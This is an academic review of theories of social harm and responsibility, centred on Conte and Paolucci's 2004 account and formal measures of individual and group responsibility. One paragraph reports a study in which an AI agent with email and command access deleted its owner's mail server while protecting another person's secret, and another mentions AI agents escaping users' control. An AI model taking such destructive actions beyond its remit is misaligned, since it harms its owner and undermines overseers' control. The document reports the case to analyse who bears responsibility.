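Task-based responsibility comes from a role, such as being someone's doctor, or from a commitment. Mary is responsible to John for his urgent fax because she promised to send it and he counts on her. For Conte and Paolucci, counting on her means that John believes she can send the fax, has an obligation to send it, will send it, and knows he is counting on her. He also expects the fax to require nothing more from him, so he stops thinking about it.

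If she fails to send the fax, he loses in three ways. He has wasted the effort of finding and persuading her, which is a *delegation* cost. He bears an *opportunity* cost because he gave up other ways of sending it, such as going to a copy shop. The *investment* cost is the damage to the goal the fax was meant to serve and to any goals that depended on that one. If the fax was a bid for a contract, he may lose the contract and have no work for the assistant he has already hired.

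These losses show that a broken promise can reduce someone's power even if the promise was a favour. If Mary had refused at the start, John could still have walked to the copy shop. Her broken promise left him worse off than he was before he asked.

What Mary is responsible for depends on what she agreed to do. Sending a fax normally includes waiting for the slip that confirms how many pages went through, so she hasn't finished the job if she leaves before it prints. She doesn't have to telephone the recipient unless she agreed to, and she isn't responsible for mistakes in John's text. But if she promised to get the document there by a certain time, whatever it took, she may have to find another way to send it when the machine is broken.

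Giving one person a task also reduces the responsibility of others. In another example, a mother asks which of her children, John or Mary, will take the dog out. Both offer, and she chooses John. He forgets, and the dog ruins her new carpet. Conte and Paolucci think that Mary probably isn't responsible to her mother, who never gave her the task. Mary also has less primary responsibility for the carpet, because she could reasonably leave the dog to her brother.

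### Answering for another agent

One agent has *vicarious* responsibility for another when it has to answer for harm the other does, and people credit only the first agent with the power to prevent that harm. Parents have this responsibility for small children. Conte and Paolucci suggest that an artificial agent might be like a child in this respect, so that only its designer or user would answer for its effects on others. But when they discuss online markets, they write that automated systems can themselves be accountable and risk their reputations. Both could be true of different programs, depending on how well each can foresee harm, though Conte and Paolucci don't say how much foresight a program needs to be accountable.

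They also mention the designer and the user as if it made little difference which of them is responsible. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a case where it matters. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. One agent deleted its owner's mail server while trying to protect another person's secret. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers whose framework gave the agent such wide powers, the company that trained the model, or the agent itself.

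Under the 2004 tests, all the people and firms on this list had some power to prevent the loss, including the owner who suffered it. An investigator could sensibly use the tests to decide whom to question. Deciding how responsible each one is would require the measure of degrees that Conte and Paolucci left for later.

### The friend who knows of an affair

Responsibilities conflict when preventing one harm would cause another. A woman who knows that her best friend's husband is having an affair must either stay silent and let her friend go on looking foolish, or tell her and risk ending a long marriage. Whether she is accountable for staying silent depends on which harm her social group considers worse.

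The harm can still be objective, because the ranking doesn't change what the wife has lost or who could have prevented the loss. It should therefore affect accountability, but not harm or responsibility, which come earlier in the theory. Conte and Paolucci blur this distinction by writing in the same passage that the friend's *responsibility* depends on the ranking. If it did, nobody could tell who was responsible without first finding out what the group thought of marriage.

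Conte and Paolucci apply the same comparison to tasks. John is about to take the dog out when he notices some threatening men in front of the house, where his young sister would be alone. He should stay, because he would have to answer for a burglary if he left, but probably won't have to answer for a soiled carpet if he stays. In a much harder case, they leave open whether a doctor who refuses to perform genital cutting on a girl is responsible for the worse injuries she may suffer if someone unqualified does it instead.

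But the group's ranking can't settle every case. A Nazi officer's superiors ranked obedience above the lives of his victims, so by their ranking he would have nothing to answer for. To hold him responsible, Conte and Paolucci appeal to a "universally desirable" ranking that puts the law of nations above military duty. They are right to do so, because otherwise an officer could escape accountability by belonging to a group that shared his contempt for his victims. But some standard must then override the group's preferences, and they don't explain where it comes from.

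### Everyone who could have helped

Step 2 requires only the ability to reduce some harm to somebody, which anyone with twenty euros to spare has. The same definition makes the Queen responsible for the death of Northcott's plants, if their death was a social harm and she could have known about it.

Conte and Paolucci accept part of this consequence. They think that people who watch a burglary without intervening share responsibility for it. But they don't treat all responsible people alike. Northcott's friend also has task-based responsibility because he had promised to water the plants, while the Queen does not. They also compare a man who witnesses a rape and does nothing, though he has some power to stop it, with a woman who lends her car to an unlicensed friend, who then kills a pedestrian. The witness may have to explain why he didn't call the police, but he won't have to bear the consequences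 of the rape. They consider the woman more responsible, so she will have to pay for the damage her friend did.

Power may not explain this difference. Suppose a passer-by had as much power as the car's owner to prevent the death, because he could have stopped the unlicensed driver by taking the keys out of the ignition. Most of us would still expect the owner to pay and the passer-by, at most, to explain himself. Only the owner contributed to the accident, so causation seems to matter to accountability, although it makes no difference to responsibility in Conte and Paolucci's sense.

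Their list of extenuating factors also leaves out what a person may lose by helping. A bystander may be strong enough to stop a burglar but have good reason to fear his knife. Conte and Paolucci can treat this as a conflict between harms, since nobody has to prevent a lesser harm by suffering a worse one. But suppose a woman could pay for a stranger's operation by giving up her holiday. Losing a holiday is clearly the lesser harm, so by this reasoning she must answer for not paying. Some moral philosophers would welcome that conclusion, but few societies hold people responsible in such cases, and Conte and Paolucci wanted to describe a core idea of responsibility that different societies probably share.

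A wide definition of responsibility is useful for deciding whom to ask for an explanation, because asking is a small burden and someone with a good reason can give it. Anyone deciding who should pay also needs to know who caused the harm, who had promised to prevent it, and what preventing it would have required.

### What the agent could have known

In its full form, the definition makes agents responsible for harms they neither predicted nor wanted, which seems harsh. For example, a man walking down a street could save a life by knocking on the right door if he knew that a stranger had collapsed behind it.

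He is not responsible, though, because Conte and Paolucci include the ability to foresee harm among the powers an agent needs, and nothing in his situation indicated that anyone was ill. Responsibility in their theory depends on what an agent could have foreseen, regardless of what it did foresee, which is close to the ordinary idea of negligence. If the guard had stood chatting with her back to the visitors, she would not have seen the umbrella, but she would still be responsible because she could have turned round.

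Conte and Paolucci don't say how easy it must be for agents to find out what they can prevent. They note that agents can be wrong about this, and they allow their definitions to refer to either actual or believed power, which can give opposite answers. Suppose a man watches his neighbour's house burn with the neighbour inside. He could rescue his neighbour through the front door, which is open, but he is sure it's locked. It is better to measure his power by his chance of success, given what he knows and can easily discover. By that measure he is responsible, because he only had to try the handle. He probably wouldn't be if the only open door had been at the back, behind a high wall.

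Even when people try to assign responsibility without requiring foresight, they tend to end up requiring it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers making users strictly liable for AI agents that escape their control, as the English Animals Act 1971 does for the keepers of some dangerous animals. A strictly liable user has to answer for the damage even if she was not at fault. But the proposal requires her to have known that the agent was dangerous. If the agent had always behaved well, she would have had no warning, and she could escape liability because she couldn't have foreseen the harm.

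### The assassin with a back-up

The opposite complaint is that the theory is too lenient towards people who do exactly the harm they intend. The theory resembles the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this principle is false.

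Frankfurt began with coercion. Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts for his original reasons and the threat makes no difference to what he does, Frankfurt thought he is fully responsible, even if he would have given in had he decided otherwise. Coercion excuses people when it explains why they acted, not merely because it left them no alternative.

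This casts doubt on one of Conte and Paolucci's extenuating factors. Suppose the bank cashier hates her employer and has already decided to tell the next robber the combination. When a robber comes in with a gun, she gladly tells him. The gun limited her power to refuse as much as it would an honest cashier's, but it doesn't excuse her.

One could reply that Jones and the cashier were still able to defy the threat and take the consequences. Frankfurt therefore changed the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform some act and watches him. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

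Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, ask the same question about the outcomes of acts, which are the subject of the 2004 theory. In their example, Sam tells his friend Jack that he plans to murder the mayor because he dislikes the mayor's taxes. Jack is pleased but worries that Sam will waver, so he secretly installs a device in Sam's brain that can force him to go through with it. Sam shoots the mayor without wavering, and Jack never uses the device.

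Once the device is in place, Sam can't prevent the mayor's death, so from then on he is not responsible for it by Conte and Paolucci's definition. He isn't guilty of it either, because they hold that nobody can be guilty of a harm without being responsible for it. Jack, who could have warned the mayor, is responsible. Sam could have prevented the death earlier, before he told Jack anything, but that doesn't rescue the definition. We can suppose that Jack had always wanted the mayor dead and installed the device before Sam made his plan. Sam would then never have had the power to save the mayor, but he would still be a murderer.

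*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that such examples give us no good reason to abandon the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains a reply to them known as the *flicker of freedom*. The person waiting to intervene needs some sign that Sam is about to change his mind. Sam could have given that sign, perhaps by hesitating, so he had an alternative. This may rescue the general principle, but it doesn't help Conte and Paolucci. On their theory, Sam is responsible for the mayor's death only if he could have prevented it, and hesitating would not have saved the mayor.

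The philosopher Peter van Inwagen defended a view much closer to Conte and Paolucci's. *Reply to van Inwagen* calls it the *principle of possible prevention*: people are morally responsible for a fact only if they were once able to act so that it would not have been a fact. On this view, Sam isn't responsible for the fact that someone shot the mayor. One could still blame him for this particular shooting, which he chose to carry out, since any shooting that Jack's device produced would have been a different event. That might be enough for a moralist who wants to judge Sam. But the mayor's family has lost the same person however the shooting came about, so it isn't enough for Conte and Paolucci, who also want to know who should make up for the loss.

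Making people responsible for every outcome that their deliberate acts help to explain would be a mistake. In a second example from Fischer and Ravizza, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she can deflect it to a less populated part of the city, and she does. Her act helps to explain where the missile lands, and so why it hits the city at all. Fischer and Ravizza think she may be responsible for which district the missile hits, but not for the fact that it hits Washington. The 2004 definition implies the same, because she could change only the district.

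The two cases differ in that Elizabeth's missile was already on its way, whereas Jack's device did nothing. Beckers and colleagues test causes by holding some facts as they actually were, which suggests a repair. If we hold fixed the fact that the device did nothing, Sam could have saved the mayor by not shooting. Joan could not have saved the city under any similar assumption, because the missile really did the damage. Conte and Paolucci could therefore say that an agent is responsible for a harm if the agent could have prevented it, leaving aside any back-up cause that did not produce the harm.

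The repair also covers the council that removed the courier's bridge an hour before a flood would have destroyed it. The council is still responsible for her loss in the evening, although the flood may reduce the compensation it owes her.

### Passive responsibility and excuses

Logicians have since defined the power to prevent more exactly. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) call an agent *passively responsible* for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. An agent is *actively responsible* if its actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable from the start.

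In one example, two vehicles reach a junction, and each can drive on or wait. Both drive on and collide. Each is passively responsible, because it could have prevented the collision by waiting. Neither is actively responsible, because the other could also have prevented it.

Sam is passively responsible for the mayor's death. Jack never used the device, so the mayor would have lived if Sam had not fired and Jack had acted just as he did. The repaired version of the 2004 definition gives the same result. Sam is also actively responsible if nobody could have stopped him once he set out. But if the device was already in place and worked automatically, the death was inevitable from the start, and in this model nobody is responsible for an inevitable outcome. If three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, neither notion holds any of them responsible, so Parker and colleagues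 add another notion, based on membership of a group that guarantees the outcome.

Parker and colleagues consider knowledge necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. In their model, however, knowledge makes no difference to passive responsibility. The agents know what everyone is able to do but not what the others will do, so they always regard the actual outcome as possible. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but their model has no probabilities.

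Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) add excuses in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*. An accuser points to another plan that would have prevented the bad outcome, given what everyone else did. The accused has a *weak excuse* if the others could have acted in a way that would have made the accused's plan turn out better than the accuser's.

Suppose two waiters meet in a narrow corridor. Both step towards the window, collide and drop their trays. Each is passively responsible, because he could have stepped towards the wall. But each also has a weak excuse, because stepping towards the window would have worked if the other had stepped towards the wall. Now suppose one of them could have stood in a doorway and let the other pass, with no disadvantage to himself. He is then responsible without an excuse, because standing in the doorway would have worked whatever the other did. Parker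 and colleagues call this *inexcusable passive responsibility*. They prove that an agent minimizes its risk of such responsibility exactly when no alternative plan would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

They also considered a *strong excuse*, which requires that the accused's plan could have done better by at least as much as it actually did worse. This sounds fairer but causes problems, which they illustrate with a cleaning robot, Anna, whose success depends on how a customer, Ben, behaves. The table shows the number of jobs she completes under each of three plans.

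| | Ben's first option | Ben's second option | Ben's third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Plan C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If Anna follows plan B and Ben takes his first option, she completes three fewer jobs than she would have with plan A. Plan B never beats plan A by more than two jobs, so she has no strong excuse, and it seems she should have preferred A. By the same reasoning, she should prefer B to C and C to A. Whichever plan she chooses, she had no adequate reason to reject one of the others, and someone could hold that against her. Parker and colleagues therefore rely on weak excuses.

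Their model also ranks values, so that a more important value outweighs any number of less important ones. In the case of the affair, the friend's silence let the wife's reputation suffer but kept the marriage together, and an accuser has to count both. If the marriage ranks higher, her silence led to the better outcome and needs no excuse. If reputation ranks higher, the friend can still offer a weak excuse, such as that speaking might have ended the marriage without saving the wife's reputation.

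However, weak excuses are too easy to find. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist could say that stopping would have been worse if a lorry had been about to crash into him from behind. Without probabilities, this counts as a weak excuse even if there was no lorry for miles. Conte and Paolucci treat the case of John's car more sensibly, because they ask whether he had any reason to expect that Mary would crash. The driver had no reason to expect a lorry if the road behind him was empty.

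## Harm and responsibility among many agents and in institutions

The driver who ran the red light could have prevented the harm to the cyclist on his own. But many harms take several people to prevent, and others could have been prevented by any one of many people. Conte and Paolucci describe two ways in which people can be responsible together for such harms.

### Bystanders and teams

Train passengers who watch an assault and do nothing have a *shared* responsibility for it. So do people who buy suspiciously cheap goods that children may have made. For Conte and Paolucci, the members of a group share responsibility for a social harm when three conditions hold:

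- Each member has the power to reduce the harm.
- Each can use this power independently of the others.
- The more members use it, the more of the harm they avoid, though not necessarily in strict proportion.

No single shopper can end child labour, but each can stop buying goods made with it without anyone else's agreement. This can reduce the harm even if a shop reorders shirts by the thousand, because each sale leads on average to one more shirt being ordered. Most sales trigger no order, but one in every thousand triggers an order for a thousand shirts.

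*Collective* responsibility belongs to a team with a task. Suppose John asks two colleagues, Mary and Ron, to send his fax, and they agree without settling which of them will do it. Only one of them needs to send it, but if Mary wants to stay at home that day, she has to ring Ron first. If the fax never arrives, John can't tell from outside which of them let him down, but he can demand that the pair make up for his loss, and they decide between themselves who does so.

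Shared responsibility is a form of primary responsibility, so the passengers have it without having promised anything. Collective responsibility is task-based and exists only because John relies on the pair.

### Whether sharing dilutes responsibility

Conte and Paolucci hold that the more agents share a responsibility, the less each is accountable. In a note, they report that the philosopher Gregory Mellema finds this view unsatisfactory. According to them, he holds that everyone who shares a responsibility bears it, whereas a collective can be responsible even if some of its members are not.

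The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate the parts of accountability. Conte and Paolucci are right about repair, and Mellema's view is the better one about blame. Suppose ten households let a common drain block up, and it floods a neighbour's cellar. If repairs cost 5,000 euros, each household might owe 500, or 250 if there were twenty households. Repair costs have to be divided like this, or the neighbour would receive more than she lost. But blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If two men push a third off a roof, each is fully guilty of murder. The duty to explain isn't divided either.

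Even compensation need not reach the victim in equal shares from everyone liable. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe the legal rule of joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the whole sum from any one of those liable, who must then pursue the others for their shares. The neighbour can get her 5,000 euros even if nine of the households have moved away.

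Conte and Paolucci also think dilution helps to explain why bystanders are less likely to help when there are more of them, and they cite the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, students in separate rooms heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who believed four others were.

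Each student was clearly less likely to help when others were listening too, but a victim with more listeners isn't necessarily worse off. Suppose listeners decide independently. If two people listen and each helps with a probability of 0.62, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.38², or about 0.86. For five listeners at 0.31 each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 0.84. Both are nearly the same as the 0.85 for a single listener.

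People who can see one another don't decide independently. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, smoke drifted into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported it, but someone reported it in only 38 per cent of groups of three. If the three had decided independently, at least one would have reported it about 98 per cent of the time. People who saw the others sitting calmly could easily have concluded that there was no danger, so diluted responsibility is probably not the main reason for the difference.

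Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) found more encouraging results in security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander stepped in, and this was more likely when more people were present. These findings don't contradict the smoke experiment, because everyone in the recordings could see that something was wrong. But they suggest that a crowd can protect a victim better than one witness can, even if each member feels less responsible.

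### Five lorries on a bridge

Suppose a bridge fails if three or more overweight lorries are on it together. Five drivers ignore the weight limit and cross at the same time, and the bridge falls. If any one of them had stayed off, the other four would still have brought it down. No driver alone could have prevented the harm, so by the 2004 definition no driver is responsible for it.

Neither form of joint responsibility applies to the drivers. They don't share responsibility in Conte and Paolucci's sense, because none of them alone could even have reduced the harm. Four lorries would have done as much damage to the bridge as five. They aren't collectively responsible either, because they are strangers and nobody has given them a task.

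At most two lorries could safely cross, so any three of the five drivers did have the power to save the bridge by staying off it, whatever the other two did. There are (5 × 4 × 3) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 10 such groups of three, and no smaller group could have guaranteed the bridge's safety. In Bulling and Dastani's sense, each of the ten groups is responsible. But the council can't send a bill to ten overlapping groups. Each driver belongs to six of them, since there are six ways to pick two partners from the other four, and he may never have met any of those partners.

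A group's responsibility also depends on what it knew. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) calls a group responsible in retrospect if, at some point as events unfolded, it could have prevented the outcome given what it knew. Suppose the drivers had to choose between two bridges, one of them weak. Three of the drivers could have saved the weak bridge by taking the other one, but they had no way to know which was which.

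One can also give each driver a degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* sets the degree at 1/(k + 1) for anything that helped cause the outcome, where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a single vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, no other votes would have to change, so the degree is 1 for each voter who backed the winner.

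A driver's choice determines what happens to the bridge only if exactly two others cross. Four others crossed, so two of them would have had to stay off for his choice to matter. That makes k equal to 2 and his degree of responsibility 1/3.

*Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility* reaches the same figure in a different way. It defines the *structural degree* of a set of agents as the largest fraction the set makes up of any preventing group. If a preventing group has three drivers, one driver has a degree of 1/3, two together have 2/3, and all three have 1. The paper also defines a *functional degree*, 1/(l + 1), where l is the smallest number of steps after which the agents would have the power to prevent the outcome. If a driver could close the road by himself after one step, walking to a barrier, his functional degree is 1/2.

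The case depends on no driver being able to save the bridge alone. If one driver could have done so by parking his lorry across the road or telephoning the police in time, he would be responsible under the 2004 definition.

The five drivers' degrees of responsibility, a third each, add up to 5/3, so they can't be used as shares of the repair bill. If repairs cost 300,000 euros and each driver paid a third, the council would collect 500,000 euros.

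### What each driver expected

The drivers may not have known what the others would do. Suppose one driver thought each of the other four would cross with probability one half. The bridge would then fail with probability 11/16 if he crossed and 5/16 if he stayed off. He could have cut the risk by 6/16, or 37.5 percentage points, by staying off, which is a considerable power to reduce a harm. If he had put the others' probability at 0.9, his power would have been only about 5 points, and if he had been certain they would all cross, it would have been zero.

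Chockler and Halpern account for beliefs separately, with a measure they call *blame*. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believes before it acts. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A lorry driver who thought it equally likely that two or four others would cross has a degree of blame of 2/3, the average of the degrees of responsibility in the two cases, 1 and 1/3.

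Either way, the worse a driver thinks of the others, the less responsibility he bears. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) measure responsibility by how far a decision raised the probability of a bad outcome, but they refuse to assign probabilities to what other agents will do, partly because that would allow excuses they don't want to permit. That refusal seems right for the lorries. If all five drivers expected the worst of one another, all five were correct, and it would be strange if being correct excused them.

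### Responsibility voids

Philosophers speak of a *responsibility void* when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Duijf and Van De Putte use the name "problem of no hands" for the question of whether such voids exist in collective decisions. Naumov and Tao point out in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) that people also speak of a gap when the agent that did the damage is a child, an animal or an artificial system that cannot bear responsibility. The lorry drivers are competent adults, so the void in their case comes from how their choices combine.

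The most discussed example comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. As Da Silva (2024) recounts it in *Responsibility Gaps*, a three-member committee in an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund new safety measures. The cut makes sense only if the danger is serious, the measures would work and the workers can afford it. Suppose each member rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. If the committee votes on each point separately, each passes two to one, and everyone's pay is cut even though all three members think it shouldn't be.

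Pettit concluded that the members might not be responsible for the cut, since each had voted honestly and opposed it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider this kind of conclusion too quick. In later work they argued that at least one member is responsible if members are allowed to vote untruthfully. Each point passed by one vote, so any member could have stopped the cut by voting against a point she accepted. Under the 2004 definition, too, all three had the power to prevent it. But Conte and Paolucci also excuse people for effects that a norm prescribes. If the committee's rules require honest votes, that excuse may apply to all three members, which would again leave no one responsible.

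Duijf and Van De Putte ask whether responsibility voids can arise even when untruthful voting is permissible. If responsibility requires the power to prevent an outcome single-handedly, an ordinary unanimous vote is enough to create a void. When a committee of three votes 3–0, no member could have changed the result alone, just as no single driver could have saved the bridge.

The order of decisions can also affect who is responsible. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (*Peer Oversight*, 2026) describes three factories that choose where to dump a pollutant. If they all choose at once, none can save the fish by itself, so none is individually responsible for their death. If the decision goes through several steps, one factory sometimes reaches a point where its choice alone determines whether the fish die, and it is then responsible, but on other paths no factory is.

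### The cost of acting together

Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of group blame takes into account how easily the group's members could have coordinated. We would not expect five strangers who share no language to negotiate at a bridge, but we would judge them more harshly if they had been talking over the radio all morning.

They begin with 100 fishermen on a lake, where all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does it too. Judged one at a time, they have almost no blame, because none of them could have made much difference. Friedenberg and Halpern instead compare what happened with what the group could have arranged, for example by installing sensors or lobbying for a limit on catches. In simplified form, the group's degree of blame is

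δ × (N − c)/N,

where δ is how much less likely the arrangement would have made the harm, c is its extra cost, and N sets how much costs count. If several arrangements were possible, the one with the highest result counts.

Suppose the lorry drivers could have agreed by radio to cross in pairs, cutting the risk from 1 to 0.1 at a cost of 200 in lost time. With N at 1,000, the group's blame is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the drivers had no common language, the cost might be 900, and the blame would fall to 0.09.

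Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame by the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory. It gives each member the average amount that he or she would add to the group's blame if the members joined in random order. If the five drivers are in the same position, each gets 0.144 with the radio and 0.018 without a common language.

In their worked example, committee members bear different amounts of blame for the same outcome. Five of the seven members vote no, and a bill that everyone thinks should pass fails because it needs four votes. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that lobbying could raise it. If changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000, her blame is about 0.073. If it would have cost 500, her blame is about 0.120. A member with the same beliefs and costs as in the first case who voted yes still has a blame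 of about 0.022, because she could have lobbied the others. Conte and Paolucci would reach a similar verdict, since someone who has done nothing wrong can still have the power to prevent harm.

Using the Shapley value assumes that blame can always be fully divided. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would reject this. He compared some group wrongs to a good stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients rather than a measurable contribution from each. His comparison fits a company whose departments each did something harmless, but it fits the lorries less well because their weights simply add up.

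### Shares that follow power

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also use the Shapley value but leave out beliefs and the cost of coordination. For each group of agents, they ask how likely the harm would be if the group acted as it actually did and everyone else tried their best to prevent the harm.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If the first car had braked, there was a 0.2 chance that it would have failed to stop. For the second, the chance was 0.6. One can find their shares as follows:

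1. With both cars braking, they would have crashed with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.
2. If only the second had braked, the probability would have been 0.6. If only the first had braked, it would have been 0.2. With neither braking, it was 1.
3. The first car's failure to brake adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if we count it before the other's, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if we count it afterwards. The average is 0.64.
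4. The second car's failure adds 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 or 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the average is 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because that much risk would have existed even if both had braked. The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. Conte and Paolucci had the same idea in 2004, that responsibility depends on the power to prevent harm, but they did not quantify it.

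For the lorries, we can add the drivers to the group in random order. The first two make no difference, because the bridge will hold if the remaining three stay off. The third makes the collapse certain. Each driver is equally likely to be third, so each gets 1/5.

The table compares the measures when all five cross and when one driver stays off, in which case the bridge still falls.

| Measure | Each driver, if all five cross | Each of the four who cross | The one who stays off |
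|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent the collapse alone | None | None | None |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility* (structural) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mu and Najib | 1/5 | 1/4 | 0 |

The structural degree measures what the agents could do, regardless of what they then did, so it does not change. It is useful for deciding beforehand whom to warn. Mu and Najib's shares are the best suited to splitting the cost of repairs, because they add up to the part of the harm that the agents could have avoided.

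These shares also give drivers a reason to stay off, which the test of individual prevention does not. Suppose repairs cost 5,000 euros and each driver saves 200 by crossing. If nobody is responsible, they all cross. If each owes a fifth, a driver who expects the others to cross would save 200 by crossing but pay 1,000, so he does better to stay off, even though he can't save the bridge alone. Mu and Najib study agents that weigh rewards against responsibility in this way and show how to compute combinations of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

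With fifty drivers, each would owe only 100 euros, and they might all decide to cross and pay. Financially, this is not obviously a failure, since together they save 10,000 euros and the repairs cost 5,000. It would be a failure if someone were standing under the bridge. When money can't make up for a harm, dividing the penalty by the number of offenders makes each share too small to deter people from joining a large group.

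### Flat organisations, hierarchies and outsourcing

Conte and Paolucci thought their theory could help people design organisations. In a flat organisation, where those who carry out the tasks have equal rank, responsibility may be diluted among them, but a victim who has found them can negotiate with each directly. In a hierarchy, a manager gives a task to a subordinate, who may pass part of it on. Responsibility is then hidden rather than diluted, because an outsider can't easily find out who has to answer for the harm. Outsourcing hides it in the same way.

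Suppose a council hires a firm to inspect a bridge. The firm hires a smaller one, which sends a trainee, and he misses a crack. A cyclist who falls through the deck knows only that the bridge belongs to the council. Under Conte and Paolucci's rule that nobody can give away a responsibility, the council must still answer to her, and it can pursue the firms itself. Similarly, if John is in charge of the office fax machine and Mary breaks it, he is at least as responsible as she is. The trainee answers for harm to the public that he could have prevented, for instance if he had seen the crack and said nothing, but not for how his work affected the council's whole transport plan.

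A designer might try to make sure that exactly one person is responsible for each decision. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao prove that if two agents decide, this requires one of them to be a "dictator" who decides alone. With more than two agents, the only other possibility is an "elected dictatorship", in which the agents choose one of themselves to decide. A council could do this by electing one engineer with the authority to close bridges.

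The council would then know whom to ask, but would lose the protection of a second inspector. Hiller and colleagues note that shared responsibility can serve as a measure of redundancy, which keeps a system working when one agent fails. In one of their examples, two parts of a system can each run a costly test for a fault, and the second doesn't know whether the first has done so. They miss the fault only if both skip the test. Two inspectors are safer than one, as long as neither skips the test because he is counting on the other.

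Sometimes the responsibility of individuals seems too small for the damage. Da Silva mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which some philosophers treat as such a case because, on leading theories, the joint responsibility of the individuals involved does not cover all the harm. One answer is to hold the company responsible as well. A company can buy better ships or change how it trains crews, which perhaps no single employee can do. If it also has a board that receives reports and acts on them, it can foresee harm and deliberate, as Conte and Paolucci require of any responsible agent.

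### Harm that comes from social arrangements

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't afford anything near her work. She buys a car so she can live further out, which leaves her too little money for a deposit. She may become homeless, although the developer, the agents and the other landlords have all followed the law and the ordinary rules of business.

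Under the 2004 definition, Sandy has suffered a social harm because she has lost the power to house her children, but it is harder to say who is responsible.

The criminologist Simon Pemberton, in *Harmful Societies* (2015), makes preventability part of the definition of social harm. He measures harm against human needs, much as Doyal and Gough do, and looks for harms that a society could avoid by organising itself differently. Comparisons between countries are useful evidence of which harms are avoidable. If far fewer single mothers lose their homes in a similar country, Sandy's society could probably have protected her. Such a comparison also provides the baseline that the 2004 definition lacks.

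Conte and Paolucci make preventability a condition of responsibility rather than of harm. If a drought that nobody could have prevented ruins a village, their definition counts this as a social harm for which nobody is responsible, while Pemberton's does not count it as a social harm at all. Their definition is better for deciding who needs help, and his is better for deciding what a government should change.

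The philosopher Ann Cudd, in *Analyzing Oppression* (2006), sets stricter conditions for oppression. An institutional practice must harm people, harm them as members of a social group, benefit another group, and involve unjustified coercion. Slavery meets all four conditions, even for the captive who no longer minds it. Sandy's case is less clear, because one would have to show that the housing market harms single mothers as a group, that others gain from this, and that the pressure on her is unjustified coercion.

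An observer who measures lost power one person at a time could miss the group pattern that Cudd is looking for. A hundred evictions may look like unrelated cases of bad luck until someone notices that almost all the tenants belong to the same group. The 2004 definition allows a set of agents to be a victim, but it gives the observer no reason to look for such a pattern.

Young holds that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce a structural injustice shares responsibility for changing them. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply blame. How much people should do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act together. In the clothing trade, for example, a large retailer has power over the factories, and shoppers have the privilege of low prices. The workers have the greatest interest in better conditions, and a trade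 union may already be able to organise people.

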